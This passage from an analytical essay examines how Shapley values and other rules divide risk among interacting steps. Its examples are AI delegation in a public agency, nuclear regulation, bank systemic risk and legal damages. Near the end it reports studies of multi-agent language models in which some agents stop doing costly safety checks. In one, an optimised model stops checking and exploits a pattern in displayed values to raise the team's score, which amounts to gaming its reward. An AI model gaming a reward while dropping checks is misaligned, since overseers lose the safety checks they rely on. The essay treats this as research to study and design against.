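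*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives risk estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data needed for precise probabilities do not exist. Bands can help to identify the worst dangers, but they are too coarse for calculating each step's share. Suppose an assessor knew only that the agency's risk was between 1 and 10 points after A and B, and between 10 and 100 after all three steps. The removal effect of C could then be anything from 0 to 99 points.

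Some regulation would still depend on shares. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute, while noting that a model's risk depends on its data, computing resources and conditions of use. If components interact, such a budget needs a rule for dividing the interaction effects among them. With a limit of 4 points per step, all three of the agency's steps would pass if judged by their stand-alone effects, all three would fail if judged by their removal effects, and only B would fail if judged by Shapley shares.

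Other work describes gradual disempowerment as a chain of events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses three links, in which AI systems with general capabilities displace human labour and people then lose their autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a transfer of authority to AI, followed by the erosion of human agency, the loss of realistic ways to restore it, and permanent disempowerment. They give no probability for the outcome and insist that each transition needs its own evidence. These links make a poor list of steps because every one is necessary. Each would have a removal effect equal to the whole risk, and its Shapley share would depend only on how many links the author drew. Dividing the process by domain is no easier. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats economic, political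 and cultural disempowerment as a coupled system, in which a loss in one domain weakens people's position in the other two.

Mathematical models of delegation often have no separate steps. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses two quantities between 0 and 1, human capability H and the rate of delegation D. People learn at a rate that depends on H × (1 − D), so they learn less as they delegate more, and they also forget. If H reaches zero, learning stops, and removing the AI does not bring the skill back. An agency that has never delegated and one that has stopped delegating both have D = 0, but the first may have full capability and the second none. The risk function v cannot represent this difference, because it assigns one value to "no steps taken". If skill has been lost, undoing a step would reduce the risk by less than its removal effect in the table. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI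 Delegation* (2026) models delegation with differential equations and finds two stable outcomes with a dividing line between them. A small increase in delegation could have a lasting effect near that line and almost none elsewhere.

One can monitor the process without counting steps. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision together. It tracks how such coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and how many of their members are human. In its formal end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. These figures measure who holds power, not the probability of harm. At the first agency, they would change when the sign-off ended, because no official would then need to agree to a decision. They would not change when the trained staff was dissolved, which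 raises the risk from 5 points to 12 but leaves the same people or systems deciding. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing for that danger separately, by checking whether an organisation still has the people and knowledge to take its decisions back.

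## Using shares to decide which steps to take or reverse

An agency that has settled its list of steps and its baseline, and trusts every entry in its table of risks, still has to decide which steps to take. To test the rules on that decision, suppose the first agency can value each step's benefit in the same units as the risk. Letting AI draft decisions (A) is worth 4, dropping the official sign-off (B) is worth 7, and dissolving the trained staff (C) is worth 5. These figures replace the savings in the earlier example about small changes. The net value of a set of steps is the sum of its steps' benefits minus the risk the set adds.

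| Steps taken | Benefit | Added risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| A and C | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| B and C | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The best set is A and C, in which AI drafts the decisions, officials sign them, and the agency keeps no reserve staff. It excludes B, even though B has the largest benefit, because B makes both other steps more dangerous.

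### Comparing each benefit with a share

The obvious way to use a share is to keep every step whose benefit exceeds it. Starting with all three steps in place, the agency would get these results:

| Figure compared with the benefit | A | B | C | Steps kept | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone effect | 1 | 2 | 0 | A, B and C | 4 |
| Shapley share | 3 | 6 | 3 | A, B and C | 4 |
| Removal effect, scaled to sum to 12 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A, B and C | 4 |
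| Equal share | 4 | 4 | 4 | B and C | 6 |
| Chronological share, order A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 7 | A and B | 6 |
| Removal effect | 6 | 11 | 7 | none | 0 |

None of these comparisons identifies the best set of steps. The Shapley rule keeps all three because each step's benefit exceeds its share of the risk (4 against 3, 7 against 6 and 5 against 3). The differences of 1, 1 and 2 points correctly sum to the net value of 4. But undoing step B, which seems to be worth 1 point, would double the net value to 8, because it would remove 11 points of risk rather than B's share of 6.

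Removal effects lead to the opposite mistake if the agency acts on all of them at once. Each step's removal effect is larger than its benefit, so the agency would undo every step and lose all the benefits. Undoing any one step alone would help, but once B is gone, A's removal effect falls from 6 points to 1 and C's falls from 7 to 0, so there is no longer a reason to undo either.

The Shapley rule can pick the best set by coincidence. If B's benefit were 5 instead of 7, it would be less than B's share of 6, so the agency would drop B and keep A and C, which is the best set. But the rule drops B only if its benefit is below 6, while leaving B out is best for any benefit up to 9. Above 9, the best sets contain B and one other step, but the rule still keeps all three.

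When no interaction term is negative, as at this agency, adding other steps never lowers a step's marginal contribution. The stand-alone effect is therefore the smallest value that contribution can take, and the removal effect is the largest. A step belongs in the best set if its benefit exceeds its removal effect, and does not belong if its benefit is below its stand-alone effect. Here all three benefits fall between the two limits, so these checks cannot determine whether to include any of the steps. A Shapley share cannot determine this either, because it is an average of figures within the same range.

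### Deciding one step at a time

Agencies rarely choose a whole set of steps at once. Suppose the managers consider the steps in the order A, B, C and approve each one that raises the net value. A raises it to 3 and B raises it to 6, but C would lower it to 4, so they stop at A and B. Undoing A would then lower it to 5, and undoing B would lower it to 3. No single addition or removal would raise the net value, but replacing B with C would raise it to 8.

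The agency reaches the best set in only two of the six possible orders, those in which it considers B last. In the other four it stops at 6. The managers judge each step correctly in every order, and their only mistake is to treat those separate judgments as an answer about the set.

Working backwards from all three steps can do better. Undoing B raises the net value by 4, while undoing either A or C raises it by 2. If the agency undoes the step with the largest gain and then recalculates, it ends with A and C in place, and no further change helps. If it starts by undoing A or C instead, it gets stuck at a net value of 6.

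Choosing the largest gain first is not a reliable method, though. Suppose the benefits were 1 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Undoing B would again bring the largest gain, 7 points, and would leave A and C with a combined net value of 1. Undoing A or C as well would not raise that value. Keeping only B would have been best, with a net value of 2, but the agency ruled that out by undoing B first.

An agency can avoid the simplest traps by also considering changes to two steps at once. If it were stuck at A and B, it would then compare that pair with A and C and find the better set. With twenty steps, there are 20 single changes and 190 double changes from any starting point, compared with more than a million sets. The agency could still miss a better set that differs by three or more steps.

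A marginal contribution measures the effect of a single step with the others held fixed. To choose among sets of steps, the agency has to compare their total values, as Parfit's rescuers had to compare total lives saved. An agency that has the figures needed for Shapley shares already has the value of every set, so it can look up the best one.

### Deleting the riskiest actions

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether Shapley shares can find the actions that most need changing. They used three simulations in which language models play the part of people:

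- In an economy, 10 agents decide whether to work and how much to consume. The risk is the volatility of inflation.
- In a financial market, 10 agents trade ten industry indices. The risk is the volatility of prices.
- In a social network, 20 agents post and react to posts. The risk is polarisation, measured by the variance of the agents' beliefs.

An extreme event occurs when the risk crosses a threshold that experts chose. The researchers ran each simulation with five language models. For each combination of simulation and model, they analysed five runs that ended in an extreme event.

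The researchers treated every action by every agent at every time step as a separate contributor, which gave about 340 contributors for an average run of the economy. To find the risk of a set of actions, they reran the simulation with those actions replayed as recorded and all others replaced with a safe one. The safe action was to work and consume a fixed 80% in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing in the social network. The baseline was a run with only safe actions.

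Calculating the shares exactly would have taken too many reruns, so Tang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random orders. They checked the method on smaller runs with 4 agents and 5 time steps, for which they could calculate exact shares. The estimates were almost proportional to the exact shares, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means exactly proportional).

Summing the shares by time step suggested when the risk arose. In the economy, most of the risk usually built up long before the event, while in the market and the social network it built up shortly before. Summing by agent suggested that a minority of agents usually contributed much of the risk.

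The researchers then replaced the three or ten actions with the highest shares with safe ones and measured how far the final risk fell. They compared this with deleting random actions and with three other ways of ranking actions. Two asked a language model to score the actions. The third, Agent Tracer, estimates contributions by considering what would have happened otherwise. The table gives some of the results. Negative numbers mean the risk rose.

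| Simulation and model | Shapley, top 3 | Shapley, top 10 | Agent Tracer, top 3 | Agent Tracer, top 10 | Random 3 | Random 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, GPT-4o mini | 36.3% | 45.4% | 5.3% | 27.5% | −3.5% | 7.7% |
| Economy, Qwen-Plus | −32.1% | 1.3% | −69.7% | −27.6% | −86.4% | −16.5% |
| Market, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 50.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% | 1.2% | −4.9% |
| Market, Qwen-Plus | 52.8% | 55.5% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
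| Social network, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 25.5% | 19.0% | 32.7% | 8.0% | 11.4% |

Across the three simulations, the Shapley ranking gave the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. Agent Tracer did best in the other six, five of which involved deleting only three actions. The rankings by language models mostly did little better than chance. (In the market simulation, the published figures for deleting three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under every method, which looks like a copying error.) So the Shapley shares help identify which actions to change, usually better than the alternatives did.

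The shares still failed badly in one case, the economy run by Qwen-Plus, where deleting the three actions with the highest shares raised the risk by 32%. This was still the best result of any method; deleting three random actions raised the risk by 86%. The risk probably rose because its measure counts any change in inflation from one period to the next as an error, and inserting a few safe actions into an otherwise unchanged run could have caused sudden changes.

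A high share can be a bad guide to which step to reverse. In an invented example, one trader's purchase would push a price up by 6 and another trader's sale would push it down by 4. If the risk is the size of the price movement, it is 6 with the purchase alone, 4 with the sale alone and 2 with both. The purchase adds 6 if it comes first and lowers the risk by 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is the average, (6 − 2)/2 = 2. The sale's share is (4 − 4)/2 = 0. The purchase therefore gets all of the risk, but removing it would double the risk from 2 to 4, because nothing would offset the sale.

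Undoing the steps with the largest individual removal effects may not lower risk the most, even when undoing any one step helps. Suppose the first agency ignores benefits and wants to undo the two steps that would lower its risk the most. The removal effects are 11 points for B, 7 for C and 6 for A. Undoing B and C lowers the risk by 11 points, while undoing B and A lowers it by all 12. C has a larger removal effect than A only while B is present. The Shapley shares don't help the agency choose between A and C, because both are 3 points. The problem is worse with substitutes, since a ranking by removal effects would never select the second agency's two handovers.

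This may also explain a strange result for Agent Tracer in the market. With both Llama and Qwen-Plus, deleting its top ten actions lowered the risk less than deleting its top three. Some of the other seven actions may have reduced the risk once the first three were gone.

Tang and colleagues settled every ranking before deleting any actions. One could instead delete the action whose removal lowers the risk most, recalculate, and repeat. In the economy, choosing three actions this way would take about 1,000 reruns, compared with about 340,000 for the Shapley estimates. This method could still get stuck, as the agency did, but it would check the effect of each deletion.

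The test also replays the remaining actions exactly as recorded, so the other agents can't respond to the change. In a live system, an agent who saw a rival stop buying might start buying. The researchers hope their method will help prevent disasters by showing which agents or behaviours to restrict. To show that it can, they would have to impose the restrictions on new runs and let the agents respond.

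### Limits on each change and on the total

US nuclear regulators use an alternative to shares. When an operator wants to change a reactor's design or operation, for example by testing some valves less often, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers how much risk the change would add and how much the plant already has. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes this approach. The guide dates from 1998, and the 2018 revision was still the latest in February 2026, according to the NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

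The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a figure for the total, unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
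| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. The NRC treats all these figures as approximate guides and looks more closely at requests near a boundary. Applying them doesn't require anyone to divide a plant's present risk among its earlier changes.

Under the procedure, the operator's risk model ideally includes every earlier change, so the increase it calculates for a new change is its marginal contribution to risk, given the plant as it now is. Operators must also report the effects of approved or pending changes that the model does not yet include. The NRC gives two reasons for tracking these effects: those that build up through combinations are sometimes hard to model, and a record of the trend helps show whether an operator uses risk analysis to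 reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

An operator can submit several related changes as a package, but must assess them individually and together, explain how they are related, and compare their cumulative effect with the numerical limits. If any change in a package raises risk, the package should not create significant new combinations of failures. An operator who later wants to alter one part of an approved package must check whether the rest is still acceptable.

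In an appendix on importance measures, the NRC repeats its advisory committee's 2000 warning about groups of parts and, like the committee, prefers recalculating the total risk. Where operators can't recalculate it, they may use rankings, but their cut-offs should allow for the effect of relaxing requirements on every low-ranked part at once.

Suppose the first agency adopted a simple version of this approach and refused any step that would take its total added risk above 6 points. It could never take all three steps, whatever the order. But the limit would not determine which pair it chose, since all three pairs are within it, at 5, 1 and 6 points. If the agency considered A and then B, it would stop there, with a net value of 6, as before.

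The agency could instead submit restoring the sign-off and dissolving the reserve staff for review as one package. Together, the two changes would lower the risk from 5 points to 1 and raise the net value from 6 to 8. Considered alone, dissolving the staff would fail review and restoring the sign-off would look like a loss. The agency would still have to restore the sign-off first, to avoid a period with all 12 points of risk.

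A limit also serves a different aim from maximising net value. The NRC expects benefits to be proportionate to any added risk, but it normally allows no increase above the top limit, whatever the benefit. At the agency, the benefits of taking all three steps could be large enough to justify 12 points of risk, but a limit of 6 would still forbid taking all three. Such a limit is easier to defend if people distrust the estimated benefits, or if the harm would fall on applicants who gain little from the savings.

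Limits matter more when operators approve their own changes. US plants can already make some changes without prior NRC approval if the added risk is no more than minimal. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the commission proposed in July 2026, would let them use quantitative risk estimates to show this. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each such change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to core damage frequency, and the plant's cumulative figure would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The NRC estimated in *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for an August public meeting, that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

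The second limit guards against a gradual build-up that a moving baseline can hide. If the increases simply added up, twenty changes just under the first limit would add about 1 in 100,000, the point above which the commission would not normally consider a single request. Two hundred would use up the cumulative limit. The ACRS supports the approach but notes that the draft guidance gives operators few criteria for judging whether a change preserves safety margins and backup protections. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review a request, and the committee recommends that early audits of self-approved changes focus on them.

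### What AI delegation would need

An agency could copy the structure of these rules more easily than their numbers. Reactor operators have failure records for pumps and valves, and decades of practice in combining them. Estimates of the harm from delegation are much weaker. Reactor models are weakest on how an organisation's own performance affects a plant's risk, which the NRC acknowledges analysts cannot explicitly assess. That is also the part closest to delegation, because almost all of the agency's risk depends on what officials remember, check and are able to take over.

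Besides checking risk numbers, the NRC requires "defence in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection, partly because unknown failures do not appear in any model. A reviewer who applied this requirement might object to step C, dissolving the trained staff. According to the table, step C adds no risk once the agency has taken step A, so it would pass any numerical limit. But it removes the layer of protection that would matter most if AI drafting eroded the officials' skills faster than expected. If the table is right, the agency would give up 5 points of benefit by keeping the staff, which could be reasonable given how uncertain such a table would be.

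Approvals would also need conditions. A reviewer could allow the agency to dissolve its staff only as long as officials sign every decision. If someone later proposed dropping the sign-off, the reviewer would count the full 11 points it would add to the risk and reopen the earlier approval. Without such a condition, each department could cite an approval that was correct when the reviewer gave it.

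Reversibility is a harder problem. The NRC expects operators to phase in changes whose effects are uncertain, monitor the equipment, and correct any decline long before it endangers the public. This works for a valve that an operator can go back to testing every month, but less well for a trained staff that takes years to rebuild, especially if its former members have forgotten the work.

The penalty for reversing a step can change which set is best. If restoring the sign-off carries a 3-point penalty, an agency with all three steps in place should still restore it, because doing so gains 4 points before the penalty. But an agency that has taken only A and B should keep both, because swapping B for C would gain only 2 points before the same penalty. The best choice now can therefore depend on the order of past decisions, even for an agency that knows every figure and compares every set.

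An agency that cannot undo a step must also consider what may follow it. Suppose the agency has taken step A and estimates a probability p that later managers will drop the sign-off, regardless of what it decides about the staff.

| Choice about the trained staff | Expected net value | If p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them permanently | 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p | 4.5 |
| Dissolve them permanently | 8(1 − p) + 4p = 8 − 4p | 6 |
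| Dissolve them, but rebuild at once if the sign-off ends | 8(1 − p) + 6p = 8 − 2p | 7 |

Dissolving the staff permanently is better than keeping them when p is below 5/7 (about 71%). The option to reverse the decision is worth another 2p points, or 1 point when p is 50%. The last row assumes that rebuilding is free and immediate. If rebuilding takes time and money, the agency may do better to wait until it knows whether the sign-off will stay, provided that it loses less by waiting than it gains by keeping its options open. A review that recorded only the present increase in risk, which is zero, would leave out these effects, so reviews should also record how long each step would take to undo and how much of the risk would remain in the meantime.

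Finally, somebody has to keep the running total of risk. An agency can do this for its own handovers, as an operator does for its plant, but a limit on each agency's total would not control the risk from a fault that many agencies share. Suppose a hundred agencies each had a 10% chance of losing control of their decisions. It would be almost impossible for all of them to lose control together if the causes were unrelated, but the chance could be as high as 10% if they all relied on the same faulty model. Each agency would report 10% in either case, so a regulator would also need to keep a total across all agencies and record which systems they had in common.

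## Using shares to charge or reward those who take the steps

A regulator that keeps a running total of risk can refuse a step or charge for it. Suppose a different department owns each of the first agency's steps. Each department keeps the benefit of its step (4 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C) and pays one unit for every point of risk that the sharing rule assigns to it. The rule now affects what the agency does, because a department takes its step whenever the benefit exceeds the charge.

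| Steps taken | Risk | Net value | Shapley charges | Removal charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 6 | A 2, B 3 | A 3, B 4 |
| A and C | 1 | 8 | A 1, C 0 | A 1, C 0 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 | B 4, C 2 | B 6, C 4 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 4 | A 3, B 6, C 3 | A 6, B 11, C 7 |

Each removal charge is the step's removal effect when only the other steps in that row are in place.

When C's department dissolves the trained staff in addition to steps A and B, the Shapley rule charges it 3, although the risk rises by 7. The other 4 points raise the charge to A's department from 2 to 3 and the charge to B's from 3 to 6. Step C is worth 5 to its own department, so it goes ahead, and the net value drops from 6 to 4. The Shapley charges never exceed 3 for A or 6 for B, so those departments also gain by acting, whatever the others do. The agency ends up with all three steps and half the net value it could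 have had from A and C alone.

Under removal charges, a department gains from its step exactly what the whole agency gains. B's department would have to pay 11 to join A and C, so it stays out, and the best set, A and C, is stable. But the sets A and B, and B and C, are also stable, each with a net value of 6. An agency deciding one step at a time got stuck at these same two sets. If all three steps are in place, removal charges also collect 24 for a risk of 12.

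Shapley charges work better than removal charges when steps are substitutes. Suppose each of the second agency's handovers, D and E, is worth 4 to its manager. Together they bring benefits of 8 and a risk of 10, so the agency should make neither. But once both are in place, the removal charges are zero, so neither manager has a reason to stop. The Shapley charges are 5 each, so one manager withdraws, and the other then faces the full 10 and withdraws too. Any rule whose charges add up to the total risk gives some protection of this kind, because if nobody pays more than their own benefit, the total benefit must be at least as large as the total risk.

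### Holmström's theorem

These charges assume that everyone can see which steps each department has taken. Often nobody can see how *carefully* a department took its step, only the resulting loss. Suppose each department could spend 1 unit on precautions that would lower the joint loss by 1.5. If they divide the loss in proportion to their Shapley shares of 3, 6 and 3, B's department would save 0.75 from its own precautions, and the other two would save 0.375 each from theirs. None of them would take the precautions, although each department's precautions would lower the joint loss by more than they cost.

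In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that no rule for sharing out exactly the total can avoid this problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, restates the theorem for a team that shares what it produces, with these assumptions:

- The team has at least two members, and each chooses a level of effort that the others can't observe.
- Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns.
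- Members care only about their pay and the cost of their own effort, which rises smoothly and never at a falling rate.
- The efficient effort levels, which maximise output minus the total cost of effort, are all above zero and leave a positive surplus.
- Pay depends only on total output and always sums to it. A member's pay may be negative, which amounts to a fine.

Under these assumptions, no rule makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no member gains by changing effort alone.

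The proof starts from the efficient effort levels, where a little more effort would cost each member exactly what it added to output. A member who eases off enough to lower output by a small amount ε therefore saves about ε in effort costs. To deter this, her pay must fall by at least that much. Nobody can tell who eased off, so the same drop in output must reduce every member's pay by that much, and total pay for n members must fall by at least about nε. But total pay equals output, so it can fall by only ε, which is a contradiction if n is more than one. Border tracks the approximation errors, so the proof also covers rules under which pay changes abruptly.

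The theorem applies to hidden care, where a rule that gives every member the right incentive cannot also guarantee that the shares add up to the total. It does not measure how much a team loses or explain why Shapley charges failed for the agency's visible steps. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Each bonus is larger than that member's cost of effort, but the bonuses together are smaller than the output, so some money is always left over. In *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024), a firm takes this surplus through fixed transfers, which do not depend on output and so leave the incentive to work unchanged.

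The agency could treat its removal charges the same way. If it expected all three steps, it could promise each department a fixed refund of 4. The payments would then be 2, 7 and 3, for a total of 12, and each department would still face the full effect of its own choice. But if the departments chose only A and C, the charges would bring in 1 and the refunds would still cost 12. Fixed refunds balance the budget only for the outcome the agency expected, so an outsider has to absorb any difference. Without refunds, the collector of the charges would have a surplus of 12 from the most dangerous combination and none from the best one, which is a good reason not to let the collector also approve the steps.

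### When the charges have to add up

If no outsider can absorb the difference, Shapley charges always lead to a stable outcome, while simpler rules such as equal shares may not. Suppose step F adds 10 points of risk and is worth 8 to its owner, step G adds 2 points and is worth 4, and the two do not interact. With equal charges, G's owner starts alone and pays 2. F's owner then joins, because half of 12 is 6, which is less than 8. G's owner now pays 6 for a benefit of 4 and leaves. F's owner, left with a charge of 10, leaves too, and the cycle begins again. Under the Shapley rule, F's charge would always be 10, so its owner would stay out and G's owner would go ahead.

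*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies games in which people choose which resources to use, and the users of each resource share the cost or revenue it generates. It proves that if the shares must add up to the total, only generalised weighted Shapley values guarantee a stable outcome in every such game. These include rules with unequal weights and rules that put some participants before others. Earlier work had shown this for worst-case cost functions, but the paper shows that it holds even when the designer knows the cost functions in advance.

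Under Shapley charges, the departments behave as if they were jointly maximising total benefit minus a *discounted* risk, in which an interaction term that needs k steps counts for only 1/k of its size. Whenever a department gains by changing its choice, this difference rises by the same amount, so the changes must eventually stop. The resulting stable set can be a bad one because the discounted risk can differ from the true risk. In the agency's example, the discounted risk for all three steps is 1 + 2 + 2/2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 7 instead of 12. Subtracting 7 from the benefits of 16 gives 9, more than for any other set. Under removal charges, the corresponding figure is the true net value, so the best set is always stable, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note, but those charges need not add up to the total risk.

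A rule that adds up can also make the best set stable in a single known case. Suppose the agency charges marginal contributions in the fixed order A, C, B, whatever order the departments act in. A's department pays 1, C's pays nothing, and B's would pay 11, so the agency gets A and C. But the agency has to know the best set before it can choose the order. If B were worth 10 instead of 7, the best net value would be 9, from B with either A or C, and the same rule would still lead to A and C, which is worth 8. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) proved that no rule that adds up, uses only local information and can be applied at any scale can guarantee in general that the best set is stable. They got around this limit by adding an underlying state to the game.

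Departments might also lie about their benefits. *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* studies mechanisms that ask people what a service is worth to them, decide who gets it and divide the cost. If nobody can gain by lying, no mechanism can always both cover the cost exactly and serve the best set of users. *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* shows that, for a public good from which users can be excluded, the Shapley rule has the smallest worst-case loss of any truthful, non-random mechanism that covers the cost and treats equals equally. Such a good costs the same for one user as for many, much as the second agency's faulty model creates 10 points of risk whether there is one handover or two. The result gives less support for using the rule at the first agency, where the steps make each other more dangerous.

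### Charging banks for systemic risk

Bank regulators face this problem. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail, expecting little effect on other banks. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared what its failure would do to the wider economy. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, proposed measuring how much each institution matters to the system by using the Shapley rule to divide the system's total risk among them. Regulators could then use the shares to set capital requirements or insurance premiums.

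The example used to introduce the rule has three participants who each produce 4 units alone. The first and second produce 9 together, the first and third 10, the second and third 11, and all three 15. The Shapley shares are 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The removal effects are 4, 5 and 6. In this case they also sum to 15, because the positive interactions between pairs offset a negative three-way term. Two rules can therefore both add up to the total and still assign the participants different amounts.

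Tarashev and his co-authors measured the risk of a banking system by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes. In one hypothetical system, three big banks hold 40% of the total size and 25 small banks hold the rest. A big bank is a little over five times as large as a small one, but its share of the risk is about 18 times as large. This is because a big bank's failure can create a systemic crisis almost by itself, while a small bank's losses matter only if many others fail too. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, later proved that, other things being equal, a bank's systemic importance grows faster than its size. A charge proportional to size would therefore be too low for the largest banks.

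Size is not enough to set the charge, though. When Tarashev and colleagues applied the method to 20 large institutions with end-2007 data, the largest had the largest share of the risk. But the institution with the fourth-largest share was one of the smallest, and among the least exposed to shocks that would hit all 20 together. Its share was large because it was relatively likely to fail. The method also assigns more risk to banks that resemble the others, since they tend to fail at the same time. A bank can make itself safer by spreading its investments, yet make the system more fragile if every bank ends up with the same assets. Agencies that each choose the most reliable AI model could create the same problem by all relying on the same one.

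Regulators who agree on the Shapley rule and on the total risk can still divide it differently. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, compare two versions that differ only in how they define the risk of a subgroup of banks. If one bank lends to another and the loan adds to the system's risk, the version based on the losses each bank passes on in a crisis assigns all the added risk to the lender. The version based on how each bank changes the risk of every subgroup splits it equally between lender and borrower. Both are Shapley shares, computed from different risk functions, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them. A regulator has to decide whether to charge banks for the losses they pass on or for the risk they create.

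The charge may also be a poor guide to where protection is needed. Bluhm and Krahnen (2011), in *Default Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogeneous Asset Markets*, simulated three banks that lend to one another and hold assets that are hard to sell. A bank that suffers a loss may have to sell some of these to meet its capital requirement, and the sale lowers their price and weakens the other banks. They calculated each bank's Shapley charge, paid the charges into a fund, and searched for the best way to distribute the fund among the banks as capital. The banks with the highest charges were not necessarily the ones where extra capital did most to protect the system.

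This result comes from a small model, but the agency's figures illustrate it. A and C each have a Shapley charge of 3, yet undoing C would lower the risk by 7 points and undoing A would lower it by 6. The mismatch is harmless if the charge only raises money, since a regulator can spend the fund wherever it does most good, but it matters more if the charge is meant to change behaviour. Bluhm and Krahnen describe their charge as a Pigouvian tax, which makes people bear the costs they impose on others. When risks interact, a Shapley charge does this only partly, so C's department pays for 3 of the 7 points it adds. Tasche's theorem on capital allocation leads to the same difficulty, because the gradient is the right signal for small changes but its components do not generally add up to the total risk.

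### Dividing damages in court

The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have proposed using the Shapley value to divide legal damages among wrongdoers who jointly caused a loss. Kaiserman's distinction between responsibility and liability is compatible with such a rule.

Courts do not always divide liability among the sources of a risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a case of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in a person exposed both at work and through the general environment. Luo and colleagues recount that exposure at work had raised the risk to about 1.18 times its background level. A common test requires an exposure to at least double the risk, because it is then as likely as not to have caused a particular case. The court nevertheless held the employer fully liable because it had "materially increased the risk".

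Suppose 118 workers exposed in this way become ill, 100 of whom would have become ill anyway. The employer would pay for none of them under the doubling test and for all 118 under full liability. If the effects of the two exposures add, the workplace's Shapley share is 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Paying that share of the damages in all 118 cases would cost the employer as much as paying in full for the 18 cases it caused, so this rule would give it the right incentive to prevent them.

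But each victim would then receive only 15% of the damages, because nobody can collect the rest from the general environment. Full liability protects the victim but charges the employer for more harm than it caused. The same choice would arise with AI delegation if one contributor to a loss were bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify. Shapley shares can determine what each contributor should pay, but not who should bear any part that can't be collected.

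### Credit and blame for AI agents

Teams of AI agents can have the same incentive problem as Holmström's workers. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can either answer its own question, worth 0.35, or pay to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task. In one version, the discovery is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a fixed share of that. If the share is half and the fee is 0.20, an agent that checks gives up 0.35 and pays 0.20, a total of 0.55, to receive 0.50. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore not check, even though checking would benefit the team.

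Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, began to check at close to the share the theory predicts, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly, and in its explanations it sometimes put the other agent's safety first. But in the full game, where the agents also had to pass on warnings and act on them, Fable 5 checked in only 5.6% of episodes once the fee reached 0.15.

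Rewarding agents for the team's result can lead them to stop checking. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's overall score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped checking because it had learned to predict the dangerous option from the displayed values. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. A second method, CREDIT, replays an episode with and without the check and rewards the difference, the check's marginal contribution. Agents trained this way kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller open-weight models often failed to use what they learned.

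*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of agents on Shapley credit. Each agent would receive its Shapley share of a successful run's score. To find out what a smaller team would have achieved, the method would replay the run up to the missing agent's first message, replace that agent with a fixed substitute and let the others continue. A judge would then divide each agent's credit among its messages. After a failed run, the method would find the first error, penalise it and reward later attempts at repair. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. The paper also points to SHARP, a 2026 method that uses Shapley credit for teams of agents.

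They argue that the Shapley rule discourages duplication, because an agent that repeats another's work earns almost nothing. This is true of an agent that can only copy, but if either of two agents could do the whole job alone, each gets half the credit, just as each of the second agency's handovers got half the risk.

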